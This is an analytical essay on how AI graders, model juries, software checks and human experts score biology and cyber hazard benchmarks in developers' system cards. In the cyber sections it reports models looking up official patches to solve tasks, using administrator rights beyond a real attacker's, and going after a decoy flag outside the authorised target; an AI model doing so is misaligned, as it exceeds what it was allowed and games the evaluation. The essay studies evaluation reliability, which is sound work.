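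Meta justifies releasing Code World Model by arguing that it adds little to the risk from existing open models. The multiple-choice results support this argument and don't depend on a grader, so a grading error on BioLP-Bench probably wouldn't overturn it. This is an advantage of using many tests with fixed answers. The argument would be weaker for a model that led the field.

### A jury of three models

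Reflection AI makes the same kind of argument for Beam, its first open-weight model, which it compared with 12 other open models. Its report describes the graders in more detail than the other three documents. World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test, has 96 free-response questions. A jury of Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B compared each answer with a reference explanation and an expert rubric, and an answer counted as correct if a majority accepted it.

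Beam scored 37.9%. According to SecureBio, a score of 14% is above the average for biologists with PhDs. Grading error is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If Beam's true score were 14%, the jury would have had to accept every correct answer and about 28% of the wrong ones to produce the reported score.

The jury's errors could matter more for Beam's rank. All three jurors were also among the models being ranked, and five of Beam's 12 rivals came from the jurors' developers. If the jurors favoured models from their own families, they would have raised those rivals' scores and made Beam look less capable by comparison, which would support its release. A majority vote would reduce this bias, but Pombal and colleagues found that it does not remove it.

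The tests that software marked offer a rough check for bias in the jury's grading. Beam ranked eighth and eleventh on the two capability tests that the jury graded, and first, joint third, eighth and eleventh on four biology tests that software marked. Because its ranks varied this much without a jury, its two low ranks from the jury are not clear evidence of bias.

On the other jury-graded test, a DNA screening test like Anthropic's, the rubric may be a bigger problem than the jurors. Beam often proposed methods outside the strategies the rubric covers and received little or no credit for them. Those designs may have deserved their low scores, but, as with Anthropic's test, the scoring may have rejected valid approaches, and nobody made the DNA to check.

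One benefit of Reflection AI's choice of open-weight jurors is that anyone with access to the questions and Beam's answers could run the same three models again, or have biologists mark a sample and calculate the jury's error rates. If a company hosted the grader itself, it could withdraw the model or update it without notice before anyone repeated the grading.

Human marking also needs this kind of scrutiny. In a small trial, 20 people without scientific training spent five hours planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, half of them with Beam and half with Kimi K3. One expert marked the plans. Seventeen people scored zero, while one person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support such a firm conclusion, because no group worked without a model and the result depended largely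 on one expert's opinion of one plan. A second expert could easily have marked that plan too.

### Three definitions of refusal in one report

Reflection AI also grades Beam's refusals separately from the correctness of its answers. On World-Class Biology, the jury decided correctness, while another model, described only as "a frontier model", decided whether each response was a refusal. Beam made 288 attempts, and the reported percentages correspond to 109 correct answers and 14 refusals. Its score rises from 37.9% to 39.8% if refusals are left out, and to 42.7% if they are counted as successes, as OpenAI does.

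The choice makes little difference here because Beam rarely refused. The definition of a refusal could matter much more for a cautious model, and Reflection AI uses three. Suppose that a model responds to a risky question with nothing but general background:

- On World-Class Biology, this isn't a refusal, because only an explicit statement of unwillingness counts. The jury would probably mark the answer wrong.
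- On BioTIER, a SecureBio test of whether models refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones, it is a refusal.
- In Reflection AI's general safety tests, it is an answer.

OpenAI would probably treat the same response as a "safe completion" and adjust the score for it, if its probes detected that the model was withholding something. Each definition suits its own test, but readers can learn little from a refusal rate unless they know which definition the judge applied.

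Reflection AI checked its judge only for the general safety tests. Three people independently labelled each of 600 responses. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.6 on the full set of categories and 0.8 when Reflection AI combined outright refusals with responses that steer the user towards something safer. The judge agreed with the majority label about as well as the people agreed with one another, with an alpha of 0.8, and it matched that label 91.5% of the time.

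The check is less informative about biology. The 600 responses cover 15 kinds of harm, or about 40 each if Reflection AI spread them evenly. Reflection AI also doesn't report whether the judge's roughly 51 disagreements were mostly harmful answers mistaken for refusals or the reverse. Beam refused or redirected 83.3% of harmful requests about biological weapons, compared with 78.1% for GPT-OSS-120B. A judge that was more lenient towards one model's style could produce a gap of that size.

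xAI gives readers less to work with. Its unnamed judge assessed Grok's responses to several thousand harmful requests in six languages, and xAI reports a violation rate of 0.00. Because of rounding, that could mean as many as 14 harmful answers in 3,000. A judge that mistook harmful answers for refusals would also produce a rate near zero. In xAI's separate automated audit, which used different scenarios, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 14% of chats.

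## Cyber results checked by software and by AI judges

Cyber tests are easier to grade than biology tests because software can usually confirm that an attack worked. Confirming that the model attacked the right flaw is harder, and in two of the benchmarks in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, an AI agent decides this. OpenAI doesn't name the agents or report their accuracy. The researchers who built the two benchmarks checked their own judges against people, but OpenAI found one of those judges inadequate, and Anthropic replaces the other with the model being tested.

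### When a flag was enough

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the designers hide a secret string, called the flag, and the model has to break into a system or program to read it. Software compares the model's answer with the real string. Nobody can guess a long random string, so a match proves that the model got the flag somehow. OpenAI used 63 such challenges to test GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The most capable version of GPT-5.6, Sol, scored 96.7%, and OpenAI has since retired the set as too easy.

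If the task is only to find a flaw, a crash can serve as proof. *SEC-bench* (2025) ran each submitted input on a program with a built-in sanitizer, a tool that reports memory errors, and accepted the input only if it triggered the expected report.

These checks confirm the result but don't test how the model got it. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on known flaws in browser engines and the Linux kernel. In early runs with internet access, OpenAI's models sometimes looked up the answer by downloading the official patch or the original input that triggered the flaw. Models can also succeed by using more access than a real attacker would have. Of GPT-5.5's 73 successes on kernel flaws that an ordinary user can trigger, 49 did not work without administrator rights.

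A model can also attack a system it wasn't authorised to attack. To test for this, OpenAI planted a decoy flag in a storage system outside the target and checked whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go after it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that Astra never did.

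### ExploitGym: a flag and a ruling

The most common problem is that the model breaks into the right program through a different flaw. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) give a model a known vulnerability and ask it to build a working attack that reads a protected flag. Once the model has the flag, an agent judge examines the full record of the attempt and the files the model produced to decide whether the attack used the intended vulnerability.

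That ruling widens Claude Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 from 8% by flags captured to 31% by judged successes. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, of which 157 counted as successes. GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 120 counted.

In most of the rejected cases that Wang and colleagues examined, the model had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. In a few, it decided the intended flaw was unusable and searched for another. For a hazard assessment, success through a different flaw is arguably more worrying than success through the intended one. Wang and colleagues call it an important sign of capability but leave it out of the main score to compare models on the same flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic also report only the judged score. A raw flag count beside it would show how often a model broke in by any route.

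To validate the judges, two of the benchmark's authors independently labelled 59 successful attempts and excluded one that neither could decide. A judge running on GPT-5.5 matched the human label on all 58 of the others. A judge running on Claude Opus 4.6 matched 56 (a kappa of 0.93) and mistakenly accepted 2 of the 28 attacks that had used the wrong flaw. For most models, both judges then assessed every captured flag, and people settled the 19 disagreements among 313 cases. GPT-5.5 judged its own attacks, but always alongside a judge running on another company's model.

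This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI's 2025 check of a biology grader against one expert. But Claude was the only judge in the experiments that Anthropic helped to run, including those with Mythos Preview. If it accepted wrong-flaw attacks at the same rate as in the validation sample, Mythos Preview's true total would be about 152 instead of 157. The sample had only 28 such attacks, so the true error rate could be as high as 23%. Even then, Mythos Preview would have about 136 successes, more than GPT-5.5's 120.

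### How the two developers use ExploitGym

OpenAI and Anthropic both use a version with 869 challenges. OpenAI requires the flag and a judge's confirmation, as Wang and colleagues do, but doesn't say which model is the judge or whether anyone checked its rulings. Astra succeeded on 42.4% of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on 30.3%.

A judge as accurate as the two in the validation study couldn't have produced that 12-point gap. GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags through the wrong flaw, and a judge that wrongly accepted 2 in 28 of those would have added about six successes, or less than one percentage point. To produce the gap, OpenAI's judge would have to be far less accurate or treat the two models very differently.

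Anthropic discloses more about its judge, but its choice of judge is harder to defend. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, each model judges its own attacks. Anthropic notes that experts have validated the judging method, but Wang and colleagues did so with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 as the judges, not Mythos 5.1. Pombal and colleagues found that model graders are more likely to wrongly pass their own answers. This bias would make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is safer than understating the danger.

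Anthropic shows Mythos 5.1 ahead of Mythos 5, but a different judge graded each model, so part of the improvement could come from a more lenient judge. Anthropic could rule this out by having one judge grade the existing records of all the models, without repeating the attacks.

Comparisons between developers are even less reliable. OpenAI's launch table lists 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference of about one attack out of 869. Anthropic limits each attempt to two or six hours, whereas OpenAI limits the number of tokens (the units of text a model writes) and sets no time limit. Either the judge or the type of limit could easily change which model scores higher.

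### SEC-bench Pro and its disputed judge

In SEC-bench Pro, the model being tested has to find a flaw of a given type in named source files and write an input that triggers it. The grader runs that input on the vulnerable version of the program, the version with the official patch, and the latest release. A language model then reads the results and decides whether the crash came from the target flaw.

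Lee and colleagues compared this judge with two simpler rules that need no model. The first counts any crash in the vulnerable version as a success, and the second also requires the patched version to run without crashing. After checking by hand, they counted 464 true successes across six combinations of a model and a coding agent.

| Grader | Successes credited | Credited wrongly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
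| Any crash | 581 | 117 | 0 |
| Crash before the patch, clean run after it | 289 | 29 | 204 |
| Language-model judge | 455 | 4 | 13 |

The second rule misses so many successes because a patched program can still stop with an error for some other reason. Under this rule, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had 18, 17 and 16 successes on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Their true totals were 49, 23 and 36. A developer using the rule would have concluded that the three models were about equally capable, and would have underestimated the strongest one most.

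Software checks are therefore not always more trustworthy than AI judges. The language-model judge found 97.2% of the true successes, and 99.1% of the successes it credited were true. All 17 of its errors were on the Linux kernel rather than the two browser engines.

OpenAI tested its models only on browser engines, using the May 2026 version of the benchmark, with 183 vulnerabilities in V8 and SpiderMonkey (Firefox's JavaScript engine). It still concluded that the public grader couldn't trace crashes to their root causes accurately enough, which created "an error ceiling". It therefore added a second agent, which audits the record of the attempt and checks whether repairing the target source files stops the input from working. OpenAI also reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer.

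Lee and colleagues' accuracy figures come from a later version of the benchmark, so they may have improved the judge by then. OpenAI's newer models may also produce harder cases. Or the human reviewers may have made the same mistakes as the judge, because both relied largely on where the program crashed and what kind of error it reported. Two flaws in the same file can produce similar crashes, which could lead the reviewers and the judge to the same wrong answer.

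OpenAI's repair check tests cause more directly, but it can also go wrong, because a poor repair might block the input without fixing the flaw the model used. OpenAI doesn't report comparing the new agent's rulings with those of experts. The 99.1% figure applies to the benchmark's own judge, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's scores are accurate.

### ExploitBench, where software checks every step

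Lee and Brumley (2026) chose not to use AI judges in *ExploitBench*, because they consider such judges inaccurate and biased in ways that depend on the model. Their benchmark covers 41 V8 vulnerabilities and has 16 milestones, the first of which is reaching the faulty code. They call the milestones "capability flags", although they aren't secret strings.

For the early milestones, software measures which code the input reached and compares how the vulnerable and patched versions behave. For most of the later ones, it gives the attack a challenge with fresh random values, so a model can't pass by claiming success or reusing an old answer. An attack must pass all three rounds, so the grader may miss one that works only some of the time. Lee and Brumley also closed two loopholes in early prototypes that would have let a model read the grader's secrets from disk or fake a crash.

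This certainty is limited to V8. The proof of full control depends on how that engine works, so the designers would have to devise another for a different engine. The agent judge in ExploitGym, by contrast, can assess attacks against browsers, the Linux kernel and more than 150 other software projects.

The software also doesn't check which vulnerability the model used. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the intended vulnerability, remembered a different one and used that to run its own code. ExploitBench gives full credit for this, while ExploitGym's judge should reject it.

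OpenAI acknowledges that familiarity with old vulnerabilities may have inflated the score. It built a second set from vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39.0% on this set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. The drop from 100% can't be attributed to memorisation alone, because OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of full code execution, whereas the original score also gives credit for partial progress and combines several attempts.

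Developers also have to decide how to combine attempts, even when software does all the marking. OpenAI's percentage score pools the milestones from five attempts at each vulnerability. Anthropic pools three attempts chosen at random from five, which gives a model fewer chances. Anthropic also reports the average for a single attempt, which was 11.80 of the 16 milestones for Mythos 5.1. This average is easier to interpret because it doesn't rise with the number of attempts.

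### Anthropic's own cyber tests

Anthropic built two further tests and describes their scoring scales in more detail than how results are checked. In OSS-Fuzz, a model looks for new flaws in 228 open-source projects and scores from 0.2, for causing a memory error, to 1.0, for taking control of what the program does next. Mythos 5.1 earned the top score on 17 of roughly 830 starting points, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Software could probably verify all five scoring levels, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it used software to do so. OpenAI also doesn't explain what checks the results in SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test in which a model must meet six objectives per program.

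The other Anthropic test, Firefox 147, gives the model 50 categories of known crashes in that version of the browser. The model has to build an attack that copies a secret to another directory. A program can easily check for the copy. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, and Mythos 5 in 221.

Anthropic tells the model which crash category to start from in each trial, but part of the task is to survey the crashes and choose one to develop. The card mentions no judge that checks which flaw the final attack used. The 245 successes could therefore come from dozens of flaws or from a few good ones that the model found repeatedly. An agent judge like ExploitGym's could settle this by counting the distinct flaws.

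### When the grading changes between cards

OpenAI changed the scoring or test conditions of three benchmarks between July and September 2026. The security vendor Penligent republishes GPT-5.6 Sol's launch scores, and OpenAI's table for the Astra launch gives new scores for the same model.

| Benchmark | Sol, July | Sol, September | Astra, September | Change that OpenAI describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
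| SEC-bench Pro | 71.2% | 79.1% | 85.4% | Second agent audits the root cause |
| ExploitBench | 73.5% | 78.5% | 100.0% | New scoring formula and updated infrastructure |
| ExploitGym | 33.7% | 30.3% | 42.4% | Updated version, offline throughout |

Comparing Astra's SEC-bench Pro score with Sol's from July would show a gain of 14.2 points, but 7.9 of those points come from the change in Sol's own score. On ExploitGym, the same mistake would make the gain look like 8.7 points instead of 12.1.

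OpenAI avoided this problem by publishing new scores for Sol beside Astra's. It also says in the card that the ExploitBench changes slightly raise scores, although five points is more than slight. For SEC-bench Pro, it doesn't report how many rulings the second agent overturned. Sol's score rose by the equivalent of about 14 of the 183 vulnerabilities, but the agent may have added many more successes and removed others. Fresh attempts or different settings could also account for some of the change. Readers could have isolated the grader's effect if OpenAI had graded one set of attempts both ways and published both scores.

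### How much depends on the judges

Errors by these judges probably didn't affect OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, because OpenAI also relied on tests that count any successful method. One of these, its internal Sandbox Bench, tests only whether a model can break into a target, so a recovered flag is sufficient proof. Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets, and Sol broke into one.

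OpenAI's experts also supervised Astra while it attacked a widely used browser and an operating system, and the security firm Irregular ran separate tests. Astra built a working attack on the browser in 29 hours, but OpenAI's experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. A flag check would have confirmed the first attack, and a judge like ExploitGym's, which assesses the flaw, might also have approved it, because the problem was in the copy of the browser.

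A judge's errors would matter more for a model near the boundary between risk tiers. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers but says it is getting closer to the upper one, which requires fully autonomous operations and new kinds of attack. ExploitGym's judge rejects attacks in which a model uses a flaw it found itself instead of the supplied one, so the judged score leaves out some of the behaviour most relevant to the upper tier.

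## Published tests of biology graders against human experts

Studies published outside the hazard cards have compared biology graders with human experts, and developers could report similar results. At RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, the most accurate grader differed from the experts' marks by an average of 12% of the scale on one biology test and 4% on another. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) got a worse result when it asked experts to recheck answers that its grader had passed, and they lowered the marks on more than 70% of those answers. Both organisations graded answers from models older than the ones in the 2026 cards.

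### RAND's 48 expert-marked answers

In June 2025 RAND published *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, a study of an AI grader for dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that can be used for medicine or weapons. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models factual questions and had them write instructions for common laboratory techniques that someone could use to make stand-ins for biological threats. An AI model scored the answers against rubrics.

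Biologists with doctorates wrote the rubrics, which list 1 to 22 criteria for each question, worth one point each. Some criteria were too rigid at first, and the researchers corrected them as they went. They still planned to work on how the rubrics handle the order of steps, which matters because a protocol can contain every required step and still fail if the steps are in the wrong order.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes the expert marks from this work, which RAND now calls BioTAQ. Three biologists with doctorates each marked 48 answers, one per question. All 48 came from Mistral-7B, a small open model.

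Persaud and colleagues found in "preliminary investigations" that the grader performed on par with human experts, but they say a firm conclusion would need a more rigorous study of its accuracy. Their caution seems right, because 48 answers from one weak model are limited evidence that the grader would be accurate on anything else.

The researchers used the grader to score 11 models, of which GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did best. Both are now several generations old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current risk. But both were far more capable than Mistral-7B, so the grader was already scoring better answers than the 48 in BioTAQ.

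### Putting a number on the error

"Parity" doesn't tell a reader how large a grader's mistakes are. Dev and colleagues measured this by running five newer models as graders on the same 48 answers and on three other expert-marked benchmarks. Their measure is the normalized mean absolute error:

normalized error = average of (|grader's mark − experts' mark| / length of the scale)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts, not its direction. On a scale from 0 to 6, a grader that is one point off on every answer has an error of 0.17.

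This measure counts uniform strictness or leniency as error, which a rank correlation does not. It also limits how far off a model's average score can be. If the normalized error is 0.12, the average is off by at most 12 points, and by less if some grades are too high and others too low. The measure doesn't show which of these is more common, so Dev and colleagues chart each grader's bias separately.

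They tried five grading methods. In the simplest, the single-rubric method, the grader gets the whole rubric in one prompt and returns one mark. In the list-of-items method, it judges each criterion separately and software adds up the points. The other three have a model rewrite the rubric, split it into weighted sub-criteria, or use software called DSPy to search for a better prompt.

The single-rubric method did best overall, cutting the error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Only the 9-point cut comes from a biology test, TwistDNA, in which an AI agent orders DNA through a supplier's software interface. The baseline there was GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model. The cuts of 21 to 25 points come from HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, and the baseline there was Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading. BioTAQ had no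 AI baseline.

The errors themselves are more informative than the cuts.

| Grader | BioTAQ, single rubric | BioTAQ, list of items | TwistDNA, single rubric | TwistDNA, list of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |
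| GPT-4.1 nano (baseline) | – | – | 0.129 | – |
| People without expertise | 0.187 | – | – | – |

On TwistDNA, GPT-4.1 was off by about a quarter of a point on the six-point scale. The experts' marks are less reliable than BioTAQ's because only one biologist marked each of the 70 records. On BioTAQ, GPT-4.1's error was 0.120. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.086 to 0.163, because there are only 48 answers.

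These grader errors can be compared with the margins in the cards. GPT-6 Astra fell 12.6 points short of OpenAI's threshold on ProtocolQA. A grader error of 0.120, or 12 points, would not quite account for that shortfall even if the grader had been too strict on every answer, but an error at the top of the interval could. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 exceeded a threshold by 0.01, and the smallest error in the table is almost four times as large.

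On BioTAQ, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error was more than double GPT-4.1's when both graded the same answers with the same single-prompt method. It was also higher than the error of people with no biology beyond introductory college courses. If a card mentions only "a model grader with an expert rubric", readers can't tell which of the two was used. Having the graders judge one item at a time nearly eliminated the differences between them on BioTAQ but made every grader worse on TwistDNA, so a developer would have to test its method on the specific task being graded.

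With DSPy, four of the five graders had the same error on TwistDNA, 0.188, and the same standard error when compared with the baseline, most likely because all four gave identical marks. If so, a developer that checked any one of them against another would have found perfect agreement, even though their error was about five times that of GPT-4.1 with the plain rubric.

### Parity with whom?

RAND's later study also compared GPT-4.1 with three research assistants, who were not experts. Each spent about four hours marking the 48 BioTAQ answers, and their average error was 0.187. After adjusting for differences between individual markers, Dev and colleagues estimated GPT-4.1's advantage at 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. They calculated that the comparison was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than 8 points.

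The graders differed more clearly in cost. Each research assistant cost $240 for the full set, while GPT-4.1 cost about 16 cents and finished in 16 seconds. Dev and colleagues recommend using graders like this to replace or supplement non-expert markers. They don't recommend doing without experts, and they encourage benchmark developers to validate their graders against experts first.

To show that GPT-4.1 grades as well as experts, RAND would also need to know how much the experts differed from one another. It treats the average of the three biologists' marks as the truth and doesn't report how far each biologist's marks were from the other two's. GPT-4.1 would be about as good as a fourth biologist if that difference were typically 0.12, but much worse if it were only 0.03. RAND has the marks, so it could calculate this without any new grading.

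### What experts found when they rechecked the passes

UK AISI tested its grader on longer answers. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes tasks in which a model writes full instructions for a scientific project, often several pages long. The grader uses a rubric from 0 to 10, where each level includes all the requirements of the levels below. It starts at the bottom and stops at the first requirement the answer misses. A score of 5 or more means the plan is "feasible". The grader marks each answer ten times, and AISI reports the median score.

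The institute then picks five feasible answers per task at random and has two experts mark them. Its published example is a harmless task, genetically engineering a petunia to resist a pesticide. The grader rated 86% of the plans from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible, and 61% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts downgraded more than 70% of the plans they rechecked.

A common reason for downgrading a plan was that the rubric required it to name the specific vector (the carrier that takes new DNA into the plant), but the grader tended to accept a generic one. Pencharz and colleagues don't report how many of the downgraded plans fell below 5. If they all did, and o1-preview's plans were typical, its 86% would drop to about a quarter.

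The institute showed the experts only answers that the grader had passed, which probably accounts for some of the downgrades. Any grader makes some generous mistakes and some harsh ones, and the answers it passes contain more of the generous ones. The experts also couldn't find good plans that the grader had rejected. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a downgrade rate above 70%, especially when the experts named a specific cause.

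Pencharz and colleagues also report that, after several rounds of changes to the rubric and prompt, the grader's scores correlated strongly with experts' marks. The two findings are compatible, since a correlation doesn't show whether a grader is too lenient.

### LifeSciBench and OpenAI's hazard cards

OpenAI describes its biology grading in most detail for a benchmark of useful research work. *LifeSciBench*, a 2026 preprint by Liu, Ho and colleagues from OpenAI and Tacit Labs, presents 750 tasks, such as designing a cloning plan or criticising another team's statistics. The 173 scientists who wrote the tasks all had PhDs and at least two years of industry experience.

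The rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. The writing guidelines required each criterion to cover a single claim, calculation or decision that a marker could judge from the answer alone. Experts reviewed every task in at least two rounds, checking the facts and making sure that the rubric rewarded only what the question asked for. Another 453 experts then assessed the tasks independently, and 96.6% agreed that they were strong test items.

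Liu and colleagues say much less about the grader than about the questions and rubrics. It judges each criterion separately, but they don't name it. They had independent experts use the same rubrics to mark a sample of the models' answers, chosen to cover different types of task, and compared the results with the automated scores. They write that they report the correlation, the average error and the agreement on passes and failures, but the paper contains none of those figures, nor the number of experts or answers in the sample. Under a strict reading of STREAM's criterion on validation, this would earn no points.

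The missing figures matter because a small grading error can change whether an answer passes. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* reports both an average score and a pass rate, because an answer can be useful without meeting every requirement. An answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. On a rubric with 25 equal criteria, it must meet 18, so one grading error can fail an answer that deserves 18 points or pass one that deserves 17.

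The choice of grader could also affect the ranking. GPT-5.5 scored 0.519 on average and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.515. If the grader was an OpenAI model, even a slight bias toward OpenAI's models could have put GPT-5.5 ahead. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it.

The preprint describes automated LifeSciBench scores with an expert spot check, but OpenAI describes the benchmark as "externally expert-judged" in its June card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The phrase may refer to the people who reviewed the tasks, or experts may have marked every answer for that card.

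Even with these gaps, OpenAI published far more about the grading of LifeSciBench than its hazard cards do about their free-response biology tests, for which they give no grader, rubric or validation. Secrecy can explain only part of the difference. OpenAI also withheld some LifeSciBench material for biological safety reasons, yet it published the number of criteria, the review process and several sample rubrics. It could describe ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench the same way, replacing any hazardous samples with harmless ones.

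### Carrying a validation over to a newer model

A grader's accuracy can differ from one model's answers to another's, even if its error rates on correct and wrong answers stay the same. The strict grader in the invented example accepts 85% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If a developer validates it on a weak model that gets 10% of questions right, it agrees with the experts on 94% of answers, and the reported score is 13%, 3 points too high. If the developer then uses it on a strong model that gets 90% right, agreement falls to 86%, and the reported score is 77%, 13 points too low.

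A developer that tests a grader on a weak model's answers also learns little about how often the grader rejects correct answers, which is the mistake that would matter most with a strong model. If only five of 48 answers are correct, the developer can measure how often the grader accepts wrong answers, but has only five answers on which to measure how often it rejects correct ones.

The grader's errors may also change as the tested models improve. Pencharz and colleagues found that newer models write more detailed answers, which expose problems in the rubric that its writers hadn't foreseen. The grader sometimes gave a plan credit for information that wasn't in the plan, and it couldn't check facts. A more fluent model might benefit from both weaknesses because its wrong answers look more plausible.

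*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. It found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk. Average agreement between AI graders and human experts across a whole benchmark could therefore mostly reflect easy cases. A developer could report agreement separately for the questions on which its new model improved.

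Answers that are better than the experts' own are harder to grade. In the comparisons by RAND, UK AISI and OpenAI, the experts used the same rubric as the grader, and UK AISI's experts followed it closely rather than using their own discretion. These comparisons therefore can't reveal gaps in the rubric. Pencharz and colleagues note that the grader gives a low score to a valid approach that the rubric doesn't include.

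GPT-6 Astra far outscores human experts on SecureBio's multiple-choice virology questions, so it may well already propose sound methods that a rubric's writers didn't think of. Developers could have experts mark some answers without the rubric and check where their marks differ from the rubric-based ones. But if the model knows more than the experts, they may also reject a good idea, and only an experiment can show whether it works. Nobody should run that experiment for dangerous work, which is one reason to prefer tests based on existing measurements.

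Keeping a test set secret doesn't rule out publishing details of how it was graded. RAND keeps BioTAQ and TwistDNA private because of their sensitive content, but it published its error figures, the number of experts and the code for its comparison without revealing any questions. Outsiders still can't repeat the marking, so they have to trust RAND's data.

Validating a grader on a public test and then using it on a secret one wouldn't solve this. The grader may have seen those public questions and answers in training, which would make it look more knowledgeable than it is on new material. Pencharz and colleagues also found that little of their work tuning a rubric and prompt carried over to tasks in other areas of science. The developer needs expert marks on the secret test and on the new model's answers.

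A small check of that kind takes little time. RAND's research assistants needed about four hours for 48 answers. At that pace, three biologists could each mark the same 48 answers from a new model in 12 hours of combined work. That is too few answers to correct a score precisely, but enough to catch a grader as lenient as the one UK AISI used on its petunia plans.

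## What outside readers found in the cards

Readers working only from public documents have found large gaps in the hazard sections of system cards, but few of their complaints concern graders. They mostly object to thresholds that don't explain a decision, weak attempts to draw out a model's best performance, and missing human scores. Developers have fixed some of these problems since 2024. One fix, replacing multiple-choice questions with free-response ones, made the grader matter more than it did when the critics wrote.

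### Three cards scored against STREAM

The most systematic comparison is by Reed and colleagues, who in October 2025 applied STREAM to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed cards of spring 2025, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was. All three cards predate STREAM, so the developers could not have used it as a checklist.

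For most tests, two of the three authors separately rated the card on each criterion and recorded the passage, table or figure behind each rating. Only one author did the initial ratings for the Gemini card, because time was short. The whole group then reviewed the ratings together. Before finalizing the scores, the group sent each company's safety team a summary with its reasons and invited objections. The main text doesn't include the number of ratings that changed as a result.

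| Card | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | Open-ended ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| OpenAI, o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench questions (its best result) | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and WMDP questions (its best results) | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The developers could improve their reporting a good deal by copying one another. Between them, the three cards at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met 8 of those, so a card that combined their best reporting would score 12 out of 23. No card met the other seven, even partly. None included a sample question from a test, a full account of how the testers prompted and equipped the model, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

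A scoring choice can hide a real improvement even when software grades the answers. For the o3 card, OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks one answer per question. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%, which suggested that OpenAI's models had stopped improving on the test. SecureBio later gave both models a harder version, in which they had to find every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suspect that the two models had reached the ceiling of the easier format, though the two versions had slightly different questions.

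SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored that advice. OpenAI has since adopted the harder format. On a free-response test, a lenient grader could hide progress in the same way by giving nearly full marks to both plausible and excellent answers.

Google DeepMind's card left out human scores and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores to Google's chart, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of these comparisons favours the model, because the virology experts had taken the harder version of the test. Even so, readers could not have told from the original chart that the model was near expert level.

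### The grader criteria

Reed and colleagues published their rating on every criterion, with reasons, in a spreadsheet that accompanies the paper. None of the findings they discuss in the paper itself is about graders, but the totals in the table above contain a clue. For tests with human scores, 23 criteria apply if the test is free-response and 20 if it is multiple-choice. They count 20 for o3's ProtocolQA, even though the answers were free text and a person or a machine had to grade them.

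OpenAI may not have made clear whether humans or a model graded ProtocolQA, in which case neither the criteria for human graders nor those for model graders would obviously apply. If so, the omission raised OpenAI's score, which would have been 48% instead of 55% with three unmet grader criteria included. Alternatively, the counts may contain errors, since the total for Anthropic's multiple-choice LAB-Bench questions is 23, three more than it should be. Either way, STREAM needs a rule for developers that don't disclose who did the grading, and the obvious one is to score them zero on all three grader criteria.

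Later cards get little credit under a strict reading of these criteria. OpenAI's gpt-oss card and Reflection AI's report on Beam each get at least half a point for naming their graders, and Reflection AI's report gets at least another half point for describing how its jury worked. Only the gpt-oss card gets any credit for reporting a check on the grader, and it gets at most half a point because the check involved one expert and the card gives no agreement figure. The cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1 get no credit on any of the three criteria.

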